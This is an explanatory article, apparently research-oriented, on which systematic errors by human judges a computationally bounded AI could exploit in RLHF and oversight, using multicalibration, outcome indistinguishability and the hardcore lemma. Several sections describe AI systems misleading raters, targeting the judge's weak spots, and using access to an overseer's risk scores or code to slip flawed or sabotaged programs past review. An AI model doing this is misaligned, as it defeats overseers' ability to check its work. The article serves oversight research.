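# Which Human Judgment Errors Can a Computationally Bounded AI Exploit?

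## What does it mean for an AI to exploit a judge's errors?

Companies train AI systems partly on human judgments. People say which of a system's answers is better, or whether its work is acceptable, and training shifts the system towards what they approved. Some of these judgments are wrong. If the errors follow a pattern, a system that learns the pattern can win approval for work that does not deserve it. Researchers in AI safety and theoretical computer science want to know which patterns a system with limited computing power can learn, since it could not exploit a pattern that would take longer than the age of the universe to compute.

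The *judge* is the person or team whose verdicts train or check an AI. An AI *exploits* the judge's errors when it gets bad work approved more often than it could if the same number of errors fell at random.

### Why training depends on human verdicts

A large language model is first trained to predict text, which does not make it helpful or truthful, so developers train it further. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the dominant method for aligning language models with human values, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes three stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on curated prompts and responses. Human raters then compare pairs of outputs, and developers use those comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to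 score any response. Finally, developers train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started.

Many people still do this for a living. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI uses AI trainers much as Google uses its thousands of quality raters. Some of the people who do such work are journalists, as *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* (Reuters Institute, 2026) describes.

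In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the human judge with a program that compares the final answer with a key or runs a set of tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that developers are now extending this approach to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where the grading relies on rubrics and other language models. This grading still depends indirectly on human judgment, because people have to write the rubrics and decide whether the grading models work well.

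Work that people judge badly is a harder problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about a system in real use. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and penalise but leaves the ones they miss, so the remaining errors are concentrated where review is weakest, even if the system doesn't intend this. In one experiment from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), human approval of a model's programs rose by 14.3% while their correctness barely changed.

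Attempts to do better are called *scalable oversight*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of making limited human oversight sufficient to align an AI during training. Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Many proposals break a hard question into smaller ones that a person can judge. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue and a human decides who won. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

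According to Bowkis and colleagues, current versions of these protocols are designed on the assumption that a single human can give a clear and correct judgment on each subtask. If that assumption fails systematically, errors on subtasks carry through to the final answer.

### Why noise averages out and patterns do not

Suppose each rater gets a yes-or-no question wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote of 11 raters is then wrong about 8% of the time, and a majority vote of 51 is wrong less than 0.2% of the time. But if it is a trick question that each rater gets wrong 70% of the time, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and a large enough panel is almost certain to be. As the panel grows, the vote converges on the answer raters tend to give, which is correct only if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong.

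Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk likewise distinguish, in RLHF data, between independent disturbances centred on a stable preference, which fade as the data grow, and a persistent shift in one direction, which survives aggregation. They hypothesise that stressful working conditions cause such a shift in raters' judgments, but have not yet tested this. Other lopsided errors are well documented. For example, people choose differently depending on whether a doctor says "90% survival" or "10% mortality". In two RLHF datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistency leaned one way instead of cancelling out. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

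Training can absorb a surprising amount of pure noise. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a common training algorithm and found that one number settles the outcome. It is J, the share of good answers that the judge approves minus the share of bad answers that the judge approves. If p is the share of bad answers that the system gives, then in their model

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

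where η is the learning rate and σ the spread of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so bad answers die out whenever J is above zero, and noise only changes how long that takes. If the judge does worse than chance, J is negative and the good answers die out.

Flipping the rewards on 40% of questions leaves J at 0.2. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a model trained with that much noise still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But another model in the same experiment collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

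This analysis holds only if the two approval rates don't depend on what the system does. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when they do. They trained small language models on long decimal sums and deliberately corrupted the program that checked the answers. Random corruption mostly just slowed learning. So did a rule that rejected correct answers written in a certain format, because the model learned to avoid the format. Rules that approved wrong answers did more harm. When the checker accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was not corrupted. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model began writing code-like text and putting an arbitrary number at the end. A third rule accepted answers that were close to correct, and within about 50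 steps the checker was approving nearly every wrong answer. In the terms of *Rate or Fate?*, J had dropped to roughly zero, which left the model nothing to learn from.

The judge's overall error rate at the start did not predict any of this. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues found that a pattern with strictly more errors did less damage than one with fewer. Their judge was a program, so applying the result to people is an inference, but it is a reasonable one because the training algorithm receives a number without any information about where it came from.

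### A model of judge, answer and error

Let x be a question put to the judge, drawn from a distribution μ that determines how often each question comes up. When the judge grades a piece of work, the work is part of the question, as in "does this program do what the customer asked?" An AI that chooses what to submit therefore partly chooses which question the judge faces.

Let f(x) be the correct answer to question x, meaning what the judge ought to say, for instance after unlimited careful review. Let H(x) be the answer the judge settles on when asked x repeatedly, which removes the noise in individual answers. The error function e(x) is 1 if H(x) differs from f(x) and 0 otherwise. The error rate ε is the probability that e(x) = 1 when x is drawn from the distribution μ.

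The class C represents the AI's limits. It contains every function that a program or circuit of size s can compute. A circuit is a fixed network of simple logic gates, and its size is the number of gates. A more capable AI has a larger s. Saying that an AI "knows" the answer means only that f is in C, and saying that it "predicts" the judge means only that H is in C.

All this assumes that f exists. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that on value-laden questions, raters often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the wording makes salient. If even unlimited review would not settle such a question, it has no correct answer, and raters cannot make an error in this sense.

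Now code "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Then

e(x) = H(x) ⊕ f(x)

where ⊕ gives 1 exactly when its two inputs differ. An AI with one circuit for H and another for f can run both and compare the results, at the cost of the two circuits plus a few gates. If that total fits within s, the AI can locate every error the judge makes. It needs no theory of human psychology beyond what went into predicting the verdicts.

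The equation can be rearranged as f(x) = H(x) ⊕ e(x), so an AI that predicts the judge perfectly and knows where the judge is wrong also knows the right answers. If the AI can't work out the right answers, then even with a perfect model of the judge it can't identify all of the judge's errors, though it may identify some.

Real systems are imperfect both at predicting the judge's answers and at finding the correct ones, which matters because the judge's errors are rare. Suppose the judge is wrong on 40 questions out of 1,000. The AI mispredicts the judge on 30 other questions and gets the answer wrong on another 30. If it flags every question where its prediction differs from its own answer, it flags 100, of which 40 are real errors. The error rate is therefore 40% among the flagged questions, compared with 4% overall. Errors like these are *locatable*, meaning that they lie in a group that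 some test in C picks out and in which errors are more common than average.

Suppose an AI looks for a judge's errors by flagging the questions on which their answers differ. The judge gets 40 questions wrong. The AI learned from the same textbooks and gets 30 of those 40 wrong in the same way, but answers every other question correctly. It flags only the judge's other 10 errors, because this method cannot find a mistake that the AI shares with the judge.

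Selling a used car gives an everyday version of each combination, with the seller in the AI's place and the buyer as judge.

| | Knows the answer | Does not know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicts the judge** | A dealer knows that the gearbox is failing and that this buyer looks only at the paintwork. | A salesman has learned that buyers pay more for a polished car and knows nothing about engines. |
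| **Does not predict the judge** | A mechanic knows that the gearbox is failing and has no idea what the buyer will check. | Someone who has inherited an uncle's car sells it to a stranger, knowing little about cars or buyers. |

The derivation covers the dealer, who can identify the cars the buyer will misjudge. The mechanic knows which cars are bad but can only guess what the buyer will miss, and the heir profits only by luck. The salesman is harder to classify. He polishes every car, so the bad ones sell along with the good ones, but he can't tell which are which. An AI is in the salesman's position when the work is too hard for both it and its judge.

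### Predictable errors, or errors in unknown places?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects an AI to capture a great deal of e. Item 20 of his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, describes raters' errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable". He argues that the best predictor of human answers has to predict the mistaken ones too, so it will correctly forecast higher scores for cases that induce mistakes, and a system that maximises the score will move towards those cases. In the model's terms, e has a short description and a modest s is enough to compute it. This claim is stronger than the derivation above, which required knowledge of f as well. The error in the survival and mortality example can be described in one line, but Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how many other errors can be.

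In a 2025 discussion of UK AISI's alignment agenda, the institute's Geoffrey Irving assumed instead that humans are wrong on some unknown ε-fraction of questions, measured against some distribution. The task is then to design a debate that copes with these errors. He grants that this is a big assumption about humans, though weaker than assuming they are unbiased.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Irving means that the errors are unknown to the people who design the protocol, while Yudkowsky means that they are predictable to a powerful learner. They could both be right, and the worst combination would be errors that the AI can see and its overseers cannot. UK AISI raises a parallel worry about a trained system's own failures. Learning theory usually guarantees success on all but an ε share of cases and treats the failures as random, whereas the worst case for safety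 is an advanced system that controls which cases it fails on.

A reader of the agenda objected that with a detailed enough model, "what error isn't systematic?" That seems right, and it is why C is needed. A slip that looks random to a colleague may be predictable to someone who has the judge's sleep records and ten years of past verdicts. Whether an error counts as noise depends on what the observer knows and how much they can compute, and the theory of multicalibration makes this dependence exact.

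UK AISI treats protection against such exploitation as an unsolved problem. Its agenda notes that judges may be systematically wrong on particular topics, or because some methods reliably "jailbreak" humans. It calls for a debate protocol that stops an AI from steering people toward the questions they get wrong, even when nobody knows which questions those are. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems for theorists, includes a version of this problem for one kind of debate and adds that human biases are highly correlated across judges and over time. Asking a second judge, or the same judge a week later, may therefore produce the same mistake.

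## When are the errors hidden from an AI of limited computing power?

The error function e(x) is deterministic, so an observer with unlimited time could list every error. But the errors are effectively random to a bounded AI if no test it can run finds them more often than random guessing would.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues made this idea precise in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), a paper on discrimination by algorithms. In their example, a bank predicts who will repay a mortgage. If few people in a poor community repay, a crude model may give everyone there the same low probability, including the residents who would have repaid. They asked for accurate predictions in every group that a program of limited size can pick out, whether or not anyone has named it. If "this person repays" is replaced with "the judge gets this question wrong", their theorems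 describe which errors a bounded AI can locate. They did not make that substitution, but their proofs allow it because the proofs hold for any pattern of outcomes.

### Right on average in every group

Let p(x) be an *error predictor*, a function that gives the probability that the judge is wrong on question x. An overseer might fit one to old verdicts that specialists have rechecked. A test c in the class C outputs 1 for the questions it picks out and 0 for the rest. The predictor is *multiaccurate* if every test c in C satisfies

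|E[c(x)(e(x) − p(x))]| ≤ α

where E is the average over questions from the distribution μ and α is the tolerance. Within the group that c picks out, the formula compares the number of errors the judge really makes with the number that p predicts. Both numbers are shares of all questions, not of the group. With a million questions and α = 0.001, they may differ by up to 1,000, whether the group contains 500,000 questions or 5,000.

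*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) uses this form. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure the gap relative to the size of the group, and only for groups above some minimum share γ of the population. Either form is easy to convert into the other. For example, an α of 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 is enough to predict the error rate to within 2 percentage points in every group that makes up at least 5% of the questions.

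Multiaccuracy still permits some very bad predictors. Suppose the judge gets 10% of tax questions wrong, and no test in C can identify which ones. A predictor could assign a 0% chance of error to half of the tax questions and 20% to the other half, splitting them by a rule too complicated for any test in C to reproduce. Its average would be right in every group that C can identify, but the individual numbers would be meaningless. An overseer who trusted them would send the "20%" questions to a second reviewer and skip the "0%" questions, even though the judge gets 10% of those wrong.

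*Multicalibration* rules this out. It requires that for every test c in C and every value v that the predictor gives,

|E[e(x) | c(x) = 1, p(x) = v] − v| ≤ α

so that among the questions in a group that p marks as 20%, the judge really is wrong about 20% of the time. In practice p has to round its predictions to a limited set of values, such as 20 bins of 5 percentage points each. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also exempt any value that p gives to only a tiny part of a group, since a handful of cases can't establish a rate.

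Both properties depend on C. If C contains only the test that accepts every question, a predictor that always outputs the overall error rate ε satisfies both. If C contains every possible function, only a predictor very close to e satisfies them.

Which errors are hidden also depends on what information x contains. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, studied chest X-rays of patients who might have a collapsed lung. They used multicalibration to sort patients into groups within which no model in their class had much power to predict the diagnosis. For nearly 30% of the patients, physicians' judgments could still improve the predictions. A physician may have examined the patient, or may use a rule that the models can't express. An AI could have the same kind of advantage over an overseer's tests if it knows something about the judge that the tests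 leave out, such as how they slept. Any such knowledge has to count as part of x.

### Building the predictor one correction at a time

A multiaccurate predictor exists for any pattern of errors, however strange. The proof is a procedure for building one:

1. Start with p(x) = ε for every question.
2. Look for a test c in C for which |E[c(x)(e(x) − p(x))]| is greater than α.
3. If the average inside the bars is positive, p is too low on that group, so add α to p(x) for every question that c picks out. If it is negative, subtract α. Move any value that ends up below 0 or above 1 to the nearer end.
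4. Repeat until no such test remains.

When the procedure stops, p is multiaccurate by definition. To see that it must stop, follow the mean squared error E[(e − p)²]. Let σ be +1 for an upward correction and −1 for a downward one. Before any values move back into range, the correction changes p to p + σαc, and multiplying out the squares gives

E[(e − p)²] − E[(e − p − σαc)²] = 2ασ·E[c(e − p)] − α²·E[c²]

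The test c passed step 2, so σ·E[c(e − p)] is greater than α and the first term on the right is greater than 2α². The second term subtracts at most α², because c is never larger than 1. The squared error therefore falls by more than α². Moving a value back into range can only reduce the error further, since e(x) is always 0 or 1.

The squared error starts at ε(1 − ε) and can't fall below zero, so the algorithm makes at most ε(1 − ε)/α² corrections. For a judge who is wrong 5% of the time, the limit is 475 corrections at α = 0.01 and 47,500 at α = 0.001. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues credit the original version of this algorithm to Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), who were studying pseudorandomness.

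For multicalibration, step 2 searches smaller groups, each containing the questions that c picks out and to which p currently gives roughly the value v. The argument about squared error still works, but each correction reduces the error by less. In the relative form, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues bound the number of corrections by a multiple of 1/(α²γ) for multiaccuracy and of 1/(α³λγ) for multicalibration, where λ is the width of a bin. If α, γ and λ are all 5%, those expressions equal 8,000 and 3.2 million. Multicalibration also takes more labelled questions, about 1/α³ at best. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) achieves that rate with a predictor that uses no randomness.

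The overseer can start from an existing model of the judge, such as a neural network, instead of a constant. Every correction lowers the squared error, so the overseer can patch this model with almost no loss of accuracy.

The finished predictor is a sum of tests from C, each multiplied by plus or minus α, so its size is roughly the size s of one test times the number of corrections. However complicated the psychology behind the judge's mistakes, a model whose size is proportional to s accounts for everything that tests of size s can detect. The constant of proportionality may be large, though. At α = 0.001, the bound allows a predictor tens of thousands of times larger than the tests, which would be hard to build if those tests are as large as a frontier AI. This is a worst-case figure, and a judge with a few well-defined weak spots would need far fewer corrections.

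Step 2 poses a harder problem because it assumes that somebody can search all of C. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that this search is about as hard as *weak agnostic learning*, which means finding a rule that matches a set of labels slightly better than chance, given only that some rule in the class does so. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time must in general grow as some power of the number of tests in C, and the number of circuits of size s grows exponentially with s. An overseer who searches for a long time without finding another test therefore hasn't shown that none exists. Likewise, training may never find a test that locates the judge's errors, even if that test fits easily within the AI's size limit.

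### How much can an AI gain by choosing its questions?

Suppose the judge's errors look to C like independent coin tosses that come up "wrong" with probability ε. In the terms above, the constant predictor p(x) = ε is already multiaccurate. Let c be any test in C, and let τ be the share of questions that it picks out. Multiaccuracy then gives

E[c(x)e(x)] ≤ ετ + α

The left-hand side is the share of all questions that c picks out and the judge gets wrong. Dividing by τ turns it into the error rate among the questions that c picks out:

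Pr[e(x) = 1 | c(x) = 1] ≤ ε + α/τ

This *selection bound* limits what an AI can gain by choosing which of the judge's ordinary questions, those drawn from μ, to exploit. It does not cover invented questions that μ would never produce. For ε = 0.05 and α = 0.001, it gives the following limits.

| Share of questions picked out (τ) | Highest possible error rate among them |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 |
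| 0.001 | 1.05, so no limit |

An AI that needs to exploit one question in ten gains almost nothing over choosing questions at random. If it can wait for one in a hundred, it may find a group with three times the usual error rate. If it can wait for one in a thousand, there is no protection. A test could pick out 1,000 questions from a million that the judge always gets wrong. Coin tosses would produce 50 errors among those questions, so the excess is 950 in a million, or 0.00095, which is within the tolerance.

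The right tolerance therefore depends on how patient the AI is and how much damage it could do with a rare success. Large groups matter most if the AI earns a small reward for each bad answer that gets through, but small groups matter too if it needs only one piece of sabotage to pass review. Keeping the error rate below 10% in every group that makes up a thousandth of the questions requires α = 0.00005, which raises the limit on corrections from 47,500 to 19 million. In general, protecting groups half as large takes up to four times as many corrections.

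The same derivation works when the predictor is not constant. The error rate in any group that c picks out is then at most α/τ above the average of p over that group.

### A judge who reviews a million programs

Suppose a judge reviews 1,000,000 computer programs and decides whether each one works. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume every program has a serious flaw, so every error is a wrong approval. The judge makes 50,000 errors. The judge is bad at spotting flaws in concurrent programs, which run several processes at once, and fairly bad at spotting them in programs that convert dates between time zones.

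| Type of program | Number | Wrongly approved | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent | 50,000 | 20,000 | 40% |
| Time zones | 50,000 | 12,000 | 24% |
| All others | 900,000 | 18,000 | 2% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 5% |

Let C contain a test that recognises each type, and suppose that within each type the errors look random to everything in C.

An AI that submits 1,000 of these programs at random gets about 50 of them approved. If it submits only concurrent programs, it gets about 400 approved, even though it can't tell in advance which ones. An AI with unlimited computing power could choose from the 50,000 programs that the judge will approve, so all 1,000 would pass. Recognising the type of program therefore gets the bounded AI eight times as many approvals as submitting at random, compared with twenty times as many for the unlimited AI.

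The judge's average error rate doesn't reveal this. Someone who rechecked a random sample of verdicts would find an error rate of about 5%, the same rate they would find if the errors were spread evenly and the AI couldn't target them.

The correction procedure finds the problem. If it starts with p = 5% everywhere, it predicts 2,500 wrong approvals among the concurrent programs, but the judge makes 20,000. The gap is 17,500 in a million, or 0.0175, far above a tolerance of 0.001. For the time-zone programs, the gap is 0.0095. For the other programs, it is 0.027 in the opposite direction, because the procedure predicts 45,000 errors and the judge makes only 18,000.

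If those three tests are the only ones that matter, the procedure makes about 530 corrections and stops with p at roughly 38%, 22% and 2.1%. It doesn't reach the true rates because α = 0.001 allows a discrepancy of 1,000 errors, which is 2 percentage points in a group of 50,000. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues shift a group by its full average gap in one step, which would take three corrections here.

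Suppose the overseer sends every program that involves concurrency or time zones to a second reviewer, who catches all the remaining flaws. This review covers 10% of the programs and removes 32,000 of the 50,000 errors. Reviewing a random 10% would remove about 5,000.

The other 18,000 errors remain, at a rate of 2%, so an AI that submits 1,000 of the other programs gets about 20 approved. It can now raise that rate much only by being very selective. At α = 0.001, some test might still pick out 10,000 of these programs with an error rate of up to 12%, and α must fall to 0.0001 to bring that limit down to 3%.

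These remaining errors can still do harm, even though they are hidden. The judge still approves 18,000 flawed programs, so an AI that submits enough flawed programs will get some through. A more capable AI, with a larger C, might also find a pattern in the errors.

### What if the AI can study the overseer's model?

If programs go to a second reviewer whenever p(x) is high, an AI that notices which programs get the second review learns something about p. The more the AI can see of p, the better a predictor p has to be.

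*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) supplies the theory for this. In its example, a medical board audits a program that predicts patients' chances of surviving for five years. The board receives patients' files, each with an outcome attached. The outcomes are either all real or all simulated from the program's predictions. In the simulated case, a patient with a predicted 70% chance of survival is recorded as a survivor with probability 70%. If the board can't tell which kind it has, the program is *outcome indistinguishable*.

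Here the board's place goes to the AI. A real pair consists of a question x and the true value of e(x). A simulated pair consists of x and a value ẽ(x) that is 1 with probability p(x) and 0 otherwise. A distinguisher A reads a pair and outputs 0 or 1. The predictor p is outcome indistinguishable if every distinguisher in the class satisfies

|Pr[A(x, e(x)) = 1] − Pr[A(x, ẽ(x)) = 1]| ≤ α

Dwork and colleagues define four levels of this property, according to how much access the distinguisher has to p. The table restates them for an AI and an overseer. In the table, s is the size of a distinguisher, q is the number of queries it can make, d is the length of a question in bits, and O(·) hides constant factors.

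| Level | What the AI can see of p | Equivalent property | Size of p that always suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing | Multiaccuracy | O(s/α²) |
| Sample access | p(x) for the question at hand | Multicalibration | O(s/α²) |
| Oracle access | p(x) for any questions it likes | Stronger than multicalibration | s·q^O(1/α²) |
| Code access | The program that computes p | Stronger than multicalibration | d to the power 2^O(1/α²) |

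**No access.** Changing the second item in a pair from 0 to 1 changes the distinguisher's output by A(x,1) − A(x,0). Real and simulated pairs differ only in how often that item is 1, so the distinguisher's advantage equals

|E[(e(x) − p(x))(A(x,1) − A(x,0))]|

For any test c, let A be the distinguisher that outputs 1 when c picks out the question and the judge got it wrong. Then A(x,1) − A(x,0) = c(x), and A's advantage equals the gap in the definition of multiaccuracy. Conversely, any distinguisher A gives two tests, one picking out the questions with A(x,1) = 1 and the other those with A(x,0) = 1, and its advantage is at most the sum of their gaps. Telling real errors from simulated ones is therefore the same task, up to a factor of two, as finding groups where p is wrong on average. Multiaccuracy fits an AI that has learned from the judge's past verdicts while the overseer keeps p secret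 and takes no visible action based on it.

**Sample access.** An AI reaches this level if it sees each question's risk score or can infer it from who reviews the work. The bad predictor for tax questions fails at this level, because a distinguisher can output 1 exactly when p(x) is 0% and the judge was wrong. It outputs 1 on 5% of the real tax pairs, since half of them have a score of 0% and the judge gets a tenth of those wrong. It never outputs 1 on simulated pairs. An AI that saw the scores could concentrate on the "0%" questions, which get no second review.

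Multicalibration is exactly what prevents this. Dwork and colleagues show that multicalibration with tolerance α/4 guarantees indistinguishability with tolerance α. Guaranteeing multicalibration from indistinguishability requires a much smaller tolerance, as small as α²γ/m, where m is the number of bins. With α and γ at 5% and 20 bins, that is about 0.000006.

Would an AI that can see a good risk score gain anything from running tests of its own? Suppose it gains G for each flawed program that the judge approves and loses L for each one that the judge rejects. If it submits the programs that some test c picks out, multiaccuracy gives

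E[c·((G + L)e − L)] ≤ E[c·((G + L)p − L)] + α(G + L)

The left-hand side is the AI's average payoff. The right-hand side is largest when c selects exactly the programs for which p(x) is greater than L/(G + L). If p is also calibrated overall, an AI that follows this rule earns about what p predicts. No test in C can beat the rule by more than roughly the tolerances, so the AI might as well use the overseer's score.

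In the million-program example, with p at the true rates, an AI that loses as much from a rejection as it gains from an approval has a threshold of 50% and should submit nothing. If it loses half as much as it gains, the threshold is 33% and only concurrent programs are worth submitting. If it loses a quarter as much, the threshold is 20% and time-zone programs are worth submitting too. Once a second reviewer covers both types, submitting flawed programs is worthwhile only if the AI loses less than 1/49 as much from a rejection as it gains from an approval. Better review and penalties for failed attempts therefore reinforce each other.

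This argument does not require full multicalibration. It requires p to be multiaccurate and calibrated over all questions together, but not within each group. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) treats the general case, in which distinguishers compare the losses from following a test with the losses from following the score. Earlier work had shown that multiaccuracy and overall calibration are enough to defeat all such distinguishers, and the 2026 paper proves that they are also, in effect, necessary.

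**Oracle access.** Here the AI can submit questions to the predictor p and read off the scores. The timing of this access matters a great deal. Suppose the AI studies p for as long as it likes and takes notes, but loses access before it sees the question it has to act on. Dwork and colleagues prove that the earlier access gives it no advantage over sample access, provided that p withstands every circuit of size s. This is because the class of all such circuits already includes a version of each test with any possible set of notes built in.

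The AI gains the extra power by asking the overseer's model questions after seeing the question that matters. Suppose a judge misjudges a long mathematical proof whenever they would misjudge an odd number of its lemmas. An AI might be unable to work out which lemmas those are. But if it can ask the overseer's model about each lemma, it can use the answers to determine whether the judge will misjudge the whole proof.

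Dwork and colleagues use this kind of dependence to prove a conditional lower bound on the predictor's size. They construct a sequence of problems, each harder than the last but easy to solve given the answers to several instances of the previous one. The predictor p has to get the first problem right because a weak distinguisher can check it directly. The distinguisher can then use those predictions to check the next problem, so p has to get that right too, and so on through the sequence. The last problem is far harder than any the distinguisher could solve alone. Their example is counting *k-cliques*, groups of k points in a network that are all connected to one another. The best known methods take time that grows as the size of the network raised to a power proportional to k. If no much faster method exists, then for some patterns of outcomes, no predictor whose size is a fixed polynomial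 in s and 1/α can withstand queries.

The construction is artificial, and nobody has shown that human errors accumulate this way. But the known method for building a predictor at this level also takes far too much computation to be practical. Each new version of the predictor has to contain copies of the previous one to answer the distinguisher's queries. Even with a single query, the size can triple with every correction, so after 475 corrections it can have grown by a factor with 227 digits.

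Dwork and colleagues argue from the gap between sample and oracle access that if courts use algorithms to predict who will reoffend, auditors should be able to query those algorithms, because a record of past predictions supports much weaker tests. The same gap is a reason for an overseer who wants to hide a judge's weak spots from an AI to keep the AI from querying the judge, especially while it is working on something the judge will see.

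**Code access.** An AI might be able to read the predictor's code because somebody published it, or because the AI stole it or helped write it. The last seems most likely, given how much of the leading labs' code AI now writes. There is always a predictor that withstands an AI that can read its code, and its size doesn't depend on how complicated the judge's errors are. But the bound on that size is doubly exponential in 1/α².

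Dwork and Tankala use this construction to obtain what they call a *supersimulator*. For any error function, there is a predictor of some size s that no test of size up to s^100 can distinguish from reality with an advantage greater than 0.1. A model can thus fool adversaries much larger than itself, which seems promising for an overseer with less computing power than the AI.

The guarantee is much less useful for a judge who is wrong 5% of the time. At a tolerance of 0.1, a predictor that always predicts that the judge is right would pass, since it is wrong on only 5% of questions. A useful guarantee needs a tolerance well below 0.05. In Dwork and Tankala's example, s may already be as large as n^(10^300), where n is the length of the question in bits. At a tolerance of 0.01, the exponent has tens of thousands of digits.

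All of these difficulties come from predictors that vary from question to question. If the judge's errors look like coin tosses of rate ε to everything in C, then p is a single number, and an AI that reads p's code learns only that number. Secrecy matters when the overseer has found weak spots in the judge but not yet repaired them, because knowing where they are helps the AI as much as it helps the overseer.

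## If errors are hard to predict, are they safe?

Errors that nobody can predict one by one may still be exploitable, because they may cluster in places that are easy to recognise. Suppose a judge is wrong on 5% of questions, and an overseer checks whether the errors are exploitable by training a model to predict them. If the best model the overseer can train is right 95% of the time, it does no better than always guessing "no error". An AI of similar size might still be able to exploit the errors.

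The theory behind this comes from computational complexity, the study of how much computation problems require. The main result here is the *hardcore lemma*, which Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995 and Thomas Holenstein strengthened in 2005. The lemma holds for any yes-or-no function, so it applies to the error function e.

### The hardcore lemma

Call e *δ-hard* for a class of programs if every program in the class mispredicts it on at least a share δ of questions. Let β be a small advantage over a coin toss, such as 1%. Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala (2026), in *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels*, state the lemma as two cases, at least one of which must hold:

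- Some vote among O(log(1/δ)/β²) tests from C predicts e correctly on at least a share 1 − δ of questions.
- There is a *hardcore set*, containing at least a share 2δ of the questions, on which no test in C predicts e correctly more than a share 1/2 + β of the time.

So if e is too hard to predict for programs large enough to run such a vote, there is a set of questions on which nothing in C predicts e much better than a coin toss would. Strictly, the theorem gives each question a weight between 0 and 1, and including each question with probability equal to its weight usually produces such a set.

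It isn't obvious that such a set exists. One program might fail on tax questions and another on medical ones, with no single set of questions on which both fail.

One proof uses a game between a setter and a guesser. The setter picks a set containing at least a share δ of the questions. The guesser picks a test from C and scores the fraction of the set on which that test predicts e correctly. Both players may randomize their choices. By John von Neumann's min-max theorem, the game has the same value whichever player commits first, which leaves two possibilities.

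If the setter can hold every test to a score of at most 1/2 + β, the setter's mix of sets gives each question a weight, and those weights are the hardcore set. Otherwise, the guesser has a mix of tests that scores more than 1/2 + β against every set the setter could pick. The questions on which at most a share 1/2 + β of the tests in that mix are right must make up less than a share δ of the total, because otherwise the setter could pick those questions and hold the mix to 1/2 + β. On all the other questions, more than a share 1/2 + β of the tests in the mix are right, so a majority vote of roughly 1/β² tests drawn from it will almost always be right. That vote mispredicts e on less than a share δ of questions, which contradicts the assumption that e is δ-hard.

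Impagliazzo's main proof builds the vote step by step, much as *boosting* does in machine learning. It finds a test that does slightly better than chance, puts more weight on the questions the vote so far gets wrong, then repeats the search with the new weights, and so on.

Both arguments give a hardcore set of density δ, and Holenstein raised this to 2δ. Gopalan and colleagues explain the factor of two by how a vote is turned into a prediction. Suppose a weighted vote gives each question a score z between −1 ("no error") and 1 ("error"), with a loss of 1 − z when the judge was wrong and 1 + z when the judge was right. Apart from a small penalty on the weights, the lowest average loss any vote can achieve equals the highest density a hardcore set can have. The vote predicts an error when its score exceeds a threshold drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1. If the judge was wrong and the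 score is 0.6, the loss is 0.4, and the prediction fails only when the threshold is above 0.6, which happens 20% of the time. The chance of a misprediction is always half the loss. So if every such prediction fails on at least a share δ of questions, the average loss is at least 2δ, and so is the highest density.

In general, no proof can guarantee a hardcore set larger than a share 2δ of all questions. With a set of that size, a program that predicted e perfectly outside the set and guessed inside it would be wrong on half the set, or a share δ of all questions.

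### The loss in program size

The lemma assumes that e is hard for large programs but concludes only that the hardcore set is hard for smaller ones. When δ is a fixed constant, hardness against programs of size s gives a hardcore set against programs of size about β²s, and *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting* (Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues, 2024) proved that for some functions no larger size is possible. If β is 1%, these programs are about 10,000 times smaller than the ones e must be hard for.

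Blanc and colleagues start from a simple case. Suppose a question contains k cues, each equally likely to mislead the judge or not, and the judge goes wrong when more than half of them mislead. A program that reads only half of the cues predicts the outcome correctly less than 80% of the time, so predicting the judge's errors well across all questions requires thousands of cues when k is in the thousands. But on any set that contains a fixed share of the questions, some single cue predicts the errors with an advantage proportional to 1/√k, because each cue has a small influence on the total. They extend this from cues to circuits by replacing each cue with a function that itself takes a very large amount of computation.

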